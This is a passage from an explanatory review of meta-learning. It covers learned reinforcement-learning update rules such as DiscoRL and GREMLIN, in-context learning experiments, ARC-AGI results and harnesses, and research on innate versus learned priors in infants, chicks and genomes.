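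The GROOVE method selects useful training worlds automatically. It trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C in the same world, then measures how much more reward the A2C agent gets. Worlds where this difference is large appear more often in training. This avoids favouring impossible worlds, where neither agent does well and the difference is small. Choosing the worlds with the lowest rewards would favour them.

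GROOVE did better than LPG in 39 Atari games, worse in 17 and equally well in one. Both used the same architecture for the rule, so this is good evidence that the choice of training worlds matters, though GROOVE was still worse than the best hand-designed algorithms. GROOVE also did better when it chose training worlds by comparison with A2C, a human-designed algorithm, than by comparison with a perfect player. Jackson and colleagues suspect that comparison with a perfect player leads GROOVE to choose worlds that are artificially hard for any learner.

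### DiscoRL

Google DeepMind applied the same idea on a much larger scale in DiscoRL (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The agents again make predictions with no fixed meaning alongside the usual ones. A neural network called the meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and returns the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should have produced. The agent then changes its weights to move its outputs towards these targets.

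The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Hundreds of agents learn from it in parallel, each in its own environment. The outer loop estimates how well the agents perform and differentiates through their updates to improve the meta-network. Some of the agents' predictions came to anticipate large rewards, and others came to anticipate how uncertain the agent would soon be about which action to take.

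The team trained two versions of the rule. Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games. Disco103 also learned from 16 ProcGen games with randomly generated levels and from the 30 tasks of DMLab-30, set in three-dimensional worlds.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | training | training |
| ProcGen and DMLab-30 | test | training |
| Crafter (survival), NetHack (dungeon exploration) and Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | test | test |

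The blogger davidlxu (2026), in *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, reports that Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, averaged over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. Disco57 beat earlier hand-designed rules there. Each agent started from scratch, so the meta-network had not simply memorised how to play. But the outer loop had used the same 57 games to develop the rule, so the score doesn't measure how well the rule transfers.

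The tests on other benchmarks are better evidence of transfer. Oh and colleagues report that the rule was better than or competitive with the state of the art on several challenging benchmarks, and that it did well in unseen environments with very different observations and actions. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those used to train it. This is a large advance on LPG and GROOVE, which still trailed hand-designed algorithms on Atari.

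Performance improved as the team increased the number, variety and complexity of the training environments, and as agents gathered more experience. Disco103 was stronger than Disco57, according to davidlxu. But Disco103's success on ProcGen and DMLab-30 no longer counts as transfer, because its training included both.

Gaspard (2026) notes in *GREMLIN* that training Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion in total. Individual agents learned for between 20 million and 200 million steps. Such long runs reduce the bias towards short-sighted rules, but they mean that each piece of evidence about a rule takes a lot of computation.

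### Random games instead of human ones

People designed all 103 of DiscoRL's training environments. Gaspard, an independent researcher, tested whether random neural networks could take their place. In each of these games, a situation consists of 32 numbers, the agent has four possible actions, and an episode lasts 128 steps. One random network determines how each action changes the numbers. The reward is

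$$r_t=-\tfrac12\,[a_t\neq\pi(s_t)]+\tfrac12\,f(s_{t+1})$$

where the bracket is 1 if the agent's action $a_t$ differs from the one that a second random network $\pi$ selects, and 0 otherwise. A third random network, $f$, scores the next situation between −1 and 1.

The games were only partly random, because Gaspard kept only those in which an agent using a version of DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, could learn to beat simple patterns of action. Gaspard then chose 16 games and trained a DiscoRL-style rule, called GREMLIN, on them from random weights, which took 616 GPU-hours. New agents learned better with GREMLIN than with the untrained rule in all 26 evaluation games: the 16 training games, four other random games and six human-designed games.

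On the four new random games, GREMLIN closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. The table gives average scores for the human-designed games after four million steps of learning.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
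| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN scored below DQN in all six games. It closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between the untrained rule and DQN, much less than on new games from its own generator. The results also varied a lot. In Space Invaders, three of GREMLIN's five agents scored over 270, but the other two scored 19 and 34, far worse than agents using the untrained rule.

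The random games give a reward at every step, so they offer little practice at waiting for one. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm to build momentum before it can reach the goal. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents almost never succeeded, but by four million steps, four of the five had learned the task. Gaspard can't tell whether the main problem is the narrow range of games or too little training. GREMLIN was trained only once, for 225 million steps, less than a hundredth of Disco57's total.

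The table is also an independent test of Disco103, which lost to DQN in four of the six games, including Breakout and Space Invaders, two of Disco103's Atari training games. The conditions were unusual for Disco103 because Gaspard's agents were small, trained briefly and received the contents of the game's memory instead of images. Oh and colleagues had shown that the rule carries over to larger agents with more data. Gaspard's results suggest that it carries over less well to smaller agents with less data.

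### Rules that language models propose

An outer loop can also use a language model to write the update rule as code. Goldie and colleagues compared this approach with training a neural network as the rule. They gave o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, a hand-written algorithm to start from and the results of its earlier proposals. It needed only tens of proposals, whereas an earlier evolutionary search for an optimiser evaluated 30,000 programs.

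PPO is a widely used hand-designed algorithm that limits how much each update can change an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, Goldie and colleagues learned replacements for this limit, training on either a simulated four-legged robot or MinAtar. The versions proposed by a language model did worse than the neural-network versions in the training environments but better in new ones. Goldie and colleagues find this unsurprising because the proposals were close to PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks. The proposals transferred well because they kept most of the inductive bias of a human design.

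The results for optimisers depended on how many inputs the rule had. With a few familiar inputs, such as the gradient and its running averages, the language model's proposals were the best in both old and new environments. When the optimiser also received information such as how inactive each neuron was, the model couldn't use it well and its proposals failed badly. Newer models may do better. In another test, using an optimiser with memory, the language model started from Adam. Its best proposal was still very similar to Adam, and it transferred better than the neural network, which had overfitted its training games.

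These comparisons favour the language model somewhat, because Goldie and colleagues tuned the step size of its optimisers separately in each test environment. They also trained each rule only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Training a second neural network of the same size to imitate the first often improved transfer a little, without any further experience in the environments. This was perhaps because the copy left out some details that the original had overfitted to. The method didn't work for the optimiser with a memory, whose behaviour over a long training run was too hard to copy.

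Goldie and colleagues couldn't try the language model on LPG because the model's search has to start from an algorithm that already works, and they knew of no suitable hand-written rule for predictions with no fixed meaning.

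## Do networks that learn from examples in their input master new kinds of task?

The update rules in DiscoRL and GREMLIN change an agent's weights. In-context learning leaves the weights fixed, so whatever a network learns about a new task has to come from the examples in its input. Good answers don't prove that the network has learned the task, because it may only have used the examples to identify which of its training tasks they come from, and that would fail on a task that wasn't in its training. These two explanations are easiest to tell apart in small experiments, where researchers know every task the network was trained on.

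### From memorising to learning

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) makes thousands of tasks out of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task has its own random matrix $A$ and random reordering $\rho$ of the ten labels, which turn every labelled picture $(x,y)$ into $(Ax,\rho(y))$. The matrix scrambles the picture, and the reordering might give every 3 the label 7. The transformer reads a series of these pictures from one task and has to predict each label before seeing it.

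The network's behaviour changed as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it memorised them all, and further examples did not improve its answers. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify the task, but its answers improved only on tasks from its training. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, its answers also improved on tasks it had not been trained on, including some made from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

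Memorising becomes harder as tasks multiply. Kirsch and colleagues also trained an ordinary network that saw only one picture at a time, and the number of tasks it could handle grew in proportion to its size. The transformer could handle a seemingly unlimited number once it had switched from memorising to learning.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hundredth picture, after 99 labelled ones. The outer loop for each learned method used only scrambled digits. Guessing would score about 10%.

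| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Japanese characters | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 | 10.2 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 | 17.5 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 | 11.1 |
| Transformer | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 | 14.6 |

The transformer beat gradient descent on all five collections and came fairly close to VSML, an earlier learner whose designers built in shared weights to help it generalise. On clothing, it did as well as a transformer trained on clothing.

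This can fairly be called a learning algorithm, but it has its own bias. Multiplying pictures of 28 by 28 pixels by a random matrix typically changes the squared distances between them by only about 5%. Pictures that were close together therefore tended to share a label in every training task, and the network could learn to rely on that. Clothing pictures follow the same pattern. Photographs follow it much less, because two photographs of dogs may have hardly any pixels in common. This is probably one reason for the low score on CIFAR-10. Ninety-nine examples are also very few for such pictures, as Kirsch and colleagues point out.

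The LSTM learned much less from the same tasks. Kirsch and colleagues traced the difference to memory. These learners were limited by how much information they could carry forward from the examples, rather than by how many weights they had.

### How many tasks are enough?

Raventós and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a similar transition in linear regression, where they could compare the network with an exact formula for an ideal memoriser. They trained transformers on $M$ random linear functions with noisy outputs. A learner that knows these functions, with weights $w_1,\dots,w_M$, and knows that each is equally likely, should predict with

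$$\hat w=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,e^{-\lVert y-Xw_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-\lVert y-Xw_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the example inputs and outputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is an average of the known weight vectors in which the better-fitting ones count for more. Given a function outside the $M$, the formula can't find it and usually settles near whichever known function fits least badly.

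With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer's errors on those functions closely matched the formula's, and it couldn't solve new ones. The training run had 128 million sequences, so each of the 64 functions appeared in about two million of them. With many more functions, the transformer did solve new ones, but it had to depart from the formula to do so, even though the formula gives the lowest possible expected loss on the training functions.

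The network therefore became more general because it did not fit its task distribution perfectly. The training objective did not reward it for handling functions outside the $M$, so its tendency to treat all linear functions alike must have come partly from the architecture and the training method. This is an example of what Ebtekar and colleagues argued about artificial data.

In a smaller version of the model, the change came at about 2,900 ($2^{11.5}$) functions. Above this threshold, the network learned much like one trained on unlimited functions. Training for four times as long made little difference in these tests.

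Later work treats the threshold as less fixed. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) explain the transition as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training tasks better than the general solution does, but it is more complicated, and each added task complicates it further. They found that a network can start with the general solution and switch to memorising later, and that the delay before the switch grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Figures such as 2,900 and 8,192 therefore depend on the network and on how long it trains, so an engineer can't use them to predict how many tasks a different learner will need.

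### TAIL: trained on images, tested on text and music

Kirsch and colleagues' tasks all had ten labels and came from small pictures. TAIL, the algorithm-implicit learner from Woerner and colleagues, is an attempt to remove both limits. It handles a task in four steps:

1. A pretrained encoder, chosen for the type of data, turns each picture, text or recording into a list of numbers.
2. TAIL moves these numbers to random positions in a longer list and leaves the other positions at zero. The positions are the same for every example in a task but change from task to task.
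3. TAIL gives each label in the task a vector drawn at random from a large learned dictionary.
4. A transformer reads the labelled and unlabelled examples together and scores each label in use for each unlabelled example.

Because the positions are random, the transformer can't learn that, say, the fortieth number usually indicates fur, so it has to compare the examples with each other. The random label vectors let it handle tasks with more labels than any training task had. If the dictionary had 100 vectors and every training task had five labels, each vector would appear in about one training task in twenty, so the transformer would have trained with all 100 before being given a test task with 100 labels.

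Woerner and colleagues trained TAIL only on images, including medical scans and pictures of everyday objects. In tests with five classes and one labelled example of each, it identified bird species with 95.5% accuracy, against 92.3% for the best other method, and blood cells with 70.3%, against 61.7%. On chest X-rays, it scored 22.2%, where guessing would give 20%. None of the other methods did much better.

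The most striking tests are on text and sound, where the tasks were to tell positive film reviews from negative ones and to sort music into five genres. The table compares TAIL with GPICL and with two simple methods that involve no meta-learning. GPICL is Kirsch and colleagues' transformer, slightly modified and trained on the same images as TAIL. Of the simple methods, a linear probe trains a linear classifier on the encoder's numbers, and ProtoHead averages those numbers for each class and picks the class with the nearest average.

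| Method | Reviews, 1 example per class | Reviews, 5 examples | Music, 1 example | Music, 5 examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 85.3% | 89.3% | 29.6% | 38.0% |
| ProtoHead | 83.9% | 88.9% | 39.1% | 54.7% |
| GPICL | 50.3% | 50.9% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| TAIL | 84.9% | 89.6% | 40.6% | 55.3% |

GPICL did no better than guessing, so TAIL's design clearly matters. But ProtoHead, which learned nothing from other tasks, came within about 1.5 percentage points of TAIL in all four tests. TAIL's transformer had not been trained on text, but the text encoder had, and it already provided most of the ability to tell a good review from a bad one.

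To find out how much the learned procedure contributes, Woerner and colleagues replaced TAIL's image encoder with a much weaker one, without retraining the transformer. With one example per class, TAIL averaged 79.5% on everyday images and ProtoHead 70.6%. This is better evidence of a transferable learning procedure than the text and music scores, because TAIL kept a clear lead even though its transformer had not trained on this kind of input. Woerner and colleagues add that TAIL's advantage is larger with the weaker encoder. That is true of its advantage over the linear probe, but its lead over ProtoHead on these images shrank from about 13 points to 9.

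Woerner and colleagues trained TAIL on tasks with at most five classes and tested it on tasks with up to 100. It was the most accurate method up to about 70 classes, but beyond that both simple methods did better. A version trained on tasks with up to 50 classes stayed ahead throughout.

Woerner and colleagues also propose a standard for such systems, called practical universality. A learner meets it if its average error never rises with more examples and eventually comes as close as we like to the lowest possible error, even on tasks with unfamiliar kinds of input and label. They prove that TAIL treats all labels alike and that the order of the examples makes no difference, but neither these proofs nor experiments with one and five examples per class can show that its error approaches the minimum. The encoder also limits TAIL, because if it discards the detail that separates two diseases,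 no number of examples will restore that detail. TAIL is also restricted to classification tasks.

### Do language models learn tasks or recognise them?

Large language models can attempt almost any task that someone can describe in words, but nobody can list the tasks their training included. Hoppmann and Scholz say it is still hard to judge how much of these models' ability is genuine meta-learning.

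Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) gave recognition a mathematical form in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Text comes from many kinds of source, and a good predictor has to infer the source from what it has read so far. A prompt with examples $S$ and a new input $x$ can work in the same way:

$$p(y\mid S,x)=\sum_T p(T\mid S)\,p(y\mid x,T)$$

Here $T$ ranges over the tasks the model learned in training, and the examples change only how probable each one is. The earlier French–English prompt shifts nearly all the probability to translation, which the model could already do.

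The formula covers both recognition and learning, so it doesn't really set one against the other. If the sum contains three familiar tasks, the model is recognising one of them. If it contains every linear function, the same formula performs regression, which most people would call learning. The important questions are how broad the model's prior over tasks is and whether it includes tasks that never appeared in the training text.

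Researchers have tested this by changing the labels in the examples. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell in twelve models, including GPT-3. Those models seem to have used the examples mainly to identify the kind of task. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels, so that praise was labelled "negative" and criticism "positive". Small models kept to the ordinary meanings, but the largest followed the swapped labels. The largest models could also do the task when the labels were unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar".

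A model that follows swapped labels is clearly using the examples, but the test is easy because the model can already tell praise from criticism and only has to switch the names of the answers. The ARC-AGI puzzles are a harder test because they use invented rules, and recent results on them are the best evidence on this question.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet devised ARC-AGI to go with a definition of intelligence that he proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill. Leaving out some details, such as an average over different courses of training, the measure is

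$$I=\underset{T}{\text{average}}\left[\omega_T\,\frac{G_T}{P_T+E_T}\right]$$

$G_T$ is how far task $T$ goes beyond what the system has practised, $P_T$ is how much of the solution the system had at the start, $E_T$ is how much relevant information it received while learning, and $\omega_T$ is how important the task is. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, with equal $G_T$. If the first has $P_T = 0.1$ and $E_T = 0.1$, and the second has $P_T = 0.6$ and $E_T = 0.2$, the first scores four times as high.

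Under this definition, a learner may have the priors that the no-free-lunch theorems require, but they lower its measured intelligence. Chollet measures these quantities with Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and ARC-AGI is a practical substitute.

In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule. To keep people and machines on roughly equal terms, the rules need only basic notions that people have from early childhood, such as objects and counting.

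ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small video games. At each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player gets no explanation of the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system needs on each level with the number people need when they first play it. A system that completes every level at least as efficiently as people scores 100%. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can train a system to memorise them.

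### Current scores and costs

Scores on both of the newer versions rose quickly. On ARC-AGI-2, the best competition entry scored 24.03% in 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in 2026 and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, these systems can cost at most $50 to run on 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

On ARC-AGI-3, the best verified score on the semi-private games was 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in a setup suited to OpenAI's models, for about $19,000. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Lowering the reasoning effort to medium in the standard setup reduced the score to 38.6% and raised the cost to about $48,000,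 because the model needed more actions to solve each game.

The table gives the December 2026 scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Tufa Labs won the separate competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

### Memory and the software around the model

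The gaps between the two columns come from the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and stores what it writes. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The providers' version preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses long records instead of dropping them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with these two changes, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official harness.

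Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the 99.9%. The harness clearly made a large difference by letting the model keep what it had already worked out, as a human player does, but it didn't supply any knowledge of the games. Kirsch and colleagues had likewise found, on a much smaller scale, that the memory available to their networks limited how well the networks learned. An in-context learner has nowhere else to store what it learns, so removing its earlier reasoning partly undoes the inner loop.

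Other harnesses do add something like an inductive bias. Zeng and colleagues' system, Schema, makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema reached 99% on the public games. That figure is a little high, because a stronger model replayed the low-scoring games and the team kept the better result. Schema builds in a human idea of how to investigate an unknown system, but no knowledge of any particular game. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra under the more general harnesses, where the model wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

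*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry whose agents try short series of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. The system never trains its weights on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in its input and its own files. It scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours.

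These results are hard to explain as recognition of whole tasks. The systems work out unstated rules in games that were hidden from their developers, and the best systems need fewer actions than most people. But the parts of the games may still be familiar. A model trained on text about thousands of puzzles and video games has probably encountered keys, doors and moving obstacles, and may only need to work out how a new game combines them. The games are also built from concepts that people share, so they don't test how a model would perform where those concepts don't help.

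### How much comes from earlier training?

By Chollet's own definition, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 isn't enough to establish high intelligence. Counting actions measures the experience a system needs within a game, which is part of $E_T$, but the score isn't adjusted for what the system knew before the game began. A person and a language model may both need 40 actions on a level, but the model has already trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Hidden games make it harder to get a good score through prior knowledge, but they don't measure how much of that knowledge a system has used.

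Systems that start without a language model come closer to controlling for this. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from random weights on the puzzles alone, including the example pairs of the test puzzles. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. It learns by changing its weights, so it isn't an in-context learner. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network at all. Their system searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for basic visual patterns, so people supplied its priors directly. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

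Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, did much better, scoring 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Frieder's system, built on a pretrained language model with 176 billion parameters, scored 87.22% there. The difference suggests that pre-training on human data supplies much of what current systems use to solve a new puzzle. We can't tell how much from this comparison, because the two systems also differ enormously in size and in the methods built around them.

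## How much prior knowledge do people bring to a new task?

People, the usual example of general learners, also bring prior knowledge to a new task. An adult who tries an ARC puzzle has decades of experience and a brain that evolution shaped. Experiments can measure how much this prior knowledge helps, but it is much harder to tell how much of it is innate.

### A video game in disguise

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much players of a simple game rely on what they already know. The player moves a figure across platforms and up ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. The researchers did not tell players the goal. In most versions, they changed only how the game looked and kept its layout, reward and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

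| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
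| Empty space is disguised, and all platforms and ladders look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Objects are plain blocks among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual clues are hidden | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the game so that the figure fell sideways raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

Players know what to do first because they know what a key is for. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but when both were shown as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did.

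Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific ones. They rank first the assumption that distinct objects are worth investigating, followed by the assumption that things that look alike behave alike. Knowing what keys and spikes do ranks lower. They add that babies acquire these ideas in roughly the same order. But the two versions of the game behind the top two places each hid two kinds of clue. Plain blocks alone added 2.5 minutes to players' times, and adding decoys to them added another 3.4. Disguised space alone added 2.9 minutes, and making every platform look different as well added another 2.9. By this measure, the four kinds of clue matter about equally.

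With all the clues hidden, so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the payment from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

To check whether the disguises had simply made the game harder to see, the team had people and a reinforcement learning agent with an added reward for curiosity play a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unhelpful ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. The agent slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network has a built-in bias towards treating things that look alike the same way.

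Even with the unhelpful pictures, people needed about 600 times fewer actions than the agent. They still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a figure and that games have goals. They may also have had a better learning procedure, and this comparison can't separate its effect from that of prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, went straight to the princess and ended the game, missing rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

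### Core knowledge

People must learn about keys and ladders from experience, but psychologists disagree about whether they also have to learn more basic facts, such as that objects continue to exist when out of sight. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others argue for what they call core knowledge. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a set of innate or early-developing systems for representing basic features of the world, such as objects, space, numbers and agents.

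The main evidence comes from measuring how long babies look at things. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. Once the babies had lost interest, the researchers put a box behind the screen. In one test, the rising screen hid the box and then stopped where the box should have blocked it. In the other, the screen swung all the way, as if the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the second event, which suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there and to block the screen. Novelty is an unlikely explanation, because they had already seen the full swing many times.

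*A cross-cultural investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition* reports that published looking-time studies put the average onset of these abilities at about ten weeks of age, while ordinary adults guess about two and a half years.

A ten-week-old baby has already had time to learn, and researchers can't ethically raise a baby without visual experience. They can do this with chicks by keeping them in darkness after they hatch. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes two-day-old chicks with no visual experience that preferred pictures of human faces to scrambled versions. This is good evidence that some visual preferences are innate, but preferring face-like patterns is much simpler than knowing that a hidden box still exists.

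### Could babies learn it instead?

Nativists and empiricists both accept that genes provide priors. Nativists think these priors concern particular domains, such as objects or number, while empiricists think they are domain-general and that knowledge of objects comes from experience (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025, *Computational origins of shape perception*).

Chicks raised with only one object can learn to recognise things by shape, which seems hard to explain without innate knowledge. To test this, Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber, recorded 80,000 pictures from the viewpoint of an agent moving around in it, and used them to train small vision transformers. They trained the networks to represent pictures from nearly the same moment as similar and other pictures as different. After training, the networks grouped new objects by shape instead of colour. They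 failed to learn this if the agent couldn't look or move around freely.

This is strong evidence that a general learner could acquire shape perception from a chick's visual experience. One weakness is that the standard training procedure also changed the colours of 80% of the pictures at random, which trains a network to rely less on colour. Pandey and colleagues respond that the retina alters images in ways that can replace these artificial changes.

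Chicks also need the right experience to recognise objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks raised with a solid-looking virtual object learned to recognise it, but those raised with a line drawing of the same object did not.

Garrido and colleagues studied whether a network could learn object permanence, which the drawbridge experiment tests. Their network, V-JEPA, learns by predicting hidden parts of ordinary videos. They showed it pairs of videos, one of them physically impossible, and used its prediction error as a measure of surprise. The best version picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on one benchmark, and a version trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance. But the networks did no better than untrained ones at detecting when one solid object passed through another, which the drawbridge experiment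 also involves.

Video from a child's point of view doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from cameras worn by three young children. On a harder benchmark, where people score about 96%, the model scored 50%, the same as guessing. A version trained on more than 1.7 million hours of other video scored only 52%, so a lack of data probably isn't the main reason for the low scores.

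A different learning procedure gave better results. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 868 hours of video from 34 children. The network is given one frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and predicts the rest of the second frame. To find an object, the researchers move a small patch of the picture and check what else the network predicts will move with it. The network scored close to 100% in most categories of a test about hands pushing and lifting objects. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

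These results show that a network with no built-in concept of objects can learn a lot about them from a modest amount of experience, but not that babies learn this way. The test leaves out object permanence, and the researchers supplied the idea that an object is whatever moves together, which is one of the principles Spelke attributes to infants. The children in the videos were at least five months old, and the single child at least nine months, by which age babies already pass many of the looking-time tests.

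### Too early to learn, too much to list

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most prior knowledge comes from evolution. His main evidence is how soon many animals can look after themselves. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Different species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Natural selection should favour such innate skills, because an animal that has to spend its first month learning to survive may die before it succeeds.

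But the genome is far too small to list all the brain's connections. Zador's calculation has four steps:

1. The human genome has about $3\times10^9$ nucleotides. Each is one of four kinds and so carries at most 2 bits, which gives $6\times10^9$ bits, or less than a gigabyte.
2. The brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons with at least $10^3$ connections each, or $10^{14}$ connections in total.
3. Naming the neuron at the other end of a connection takes $\log_2 10^{11}\approx37$ bits.
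4. Listing every connection therefore takes $37\times10^{14}=3.7\times10^{15}$ bits.

That is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if all of it described the brain. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* does have room for a full description of its wiring. The worm has only 302 neurons, so a complete table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

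The human genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a list of connections. A short rule can produce a very large network. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. But we can't infer from the calculation what the rules are like, so both sides of the debate can use it.

### General rules or compressed skills?

Empiricists can argue that a small genome has room only for general rules and experience has to supply the rest. Zador gives this view some support. The parts of the cortex that handle vision and hearing have similar wiring, which suggests that evolution reused one general design. Zador also suggests that the genome's limited space may favour rules that work for many purposes.

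Nativists can reply that the rules may be compressed descriptions of particular skills. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, showed that this is possible in artificial networks. They used a small "genome" network to set the connections of a larger one. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. They alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small one to reproduce the resulting connections.

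The large network for recognising handwritten digits had about 600,000 connections, and the small "genome" network had about 2,000 parameters. A large network built from the genome was 94% accurate before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network.

The compressed skill was quite specific, and slightly slowed the network when it learned to recognise clothes. Results were mixed with a larger network trained on photographs. Passing the first two layers through the bottleneck helped the network learn to read house numbers, and worked better than copying those layers directly. Doing the same with the last two layers made learning worse than starting from random connections. So in this experiment the bottleneck preserved both general and specific structure, depending on the layer.

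The genome is small compared with the brain, but it still has plenty of room for specific knowledge. If each of the 2,000 parameters in the digit-reading skill takes 32 bits, the skill takes 64,000 bits. The human genome could hold more than 90,000 skills of that size, although it also has to encode the rest of the body.

### Could a purely general learner work at all?

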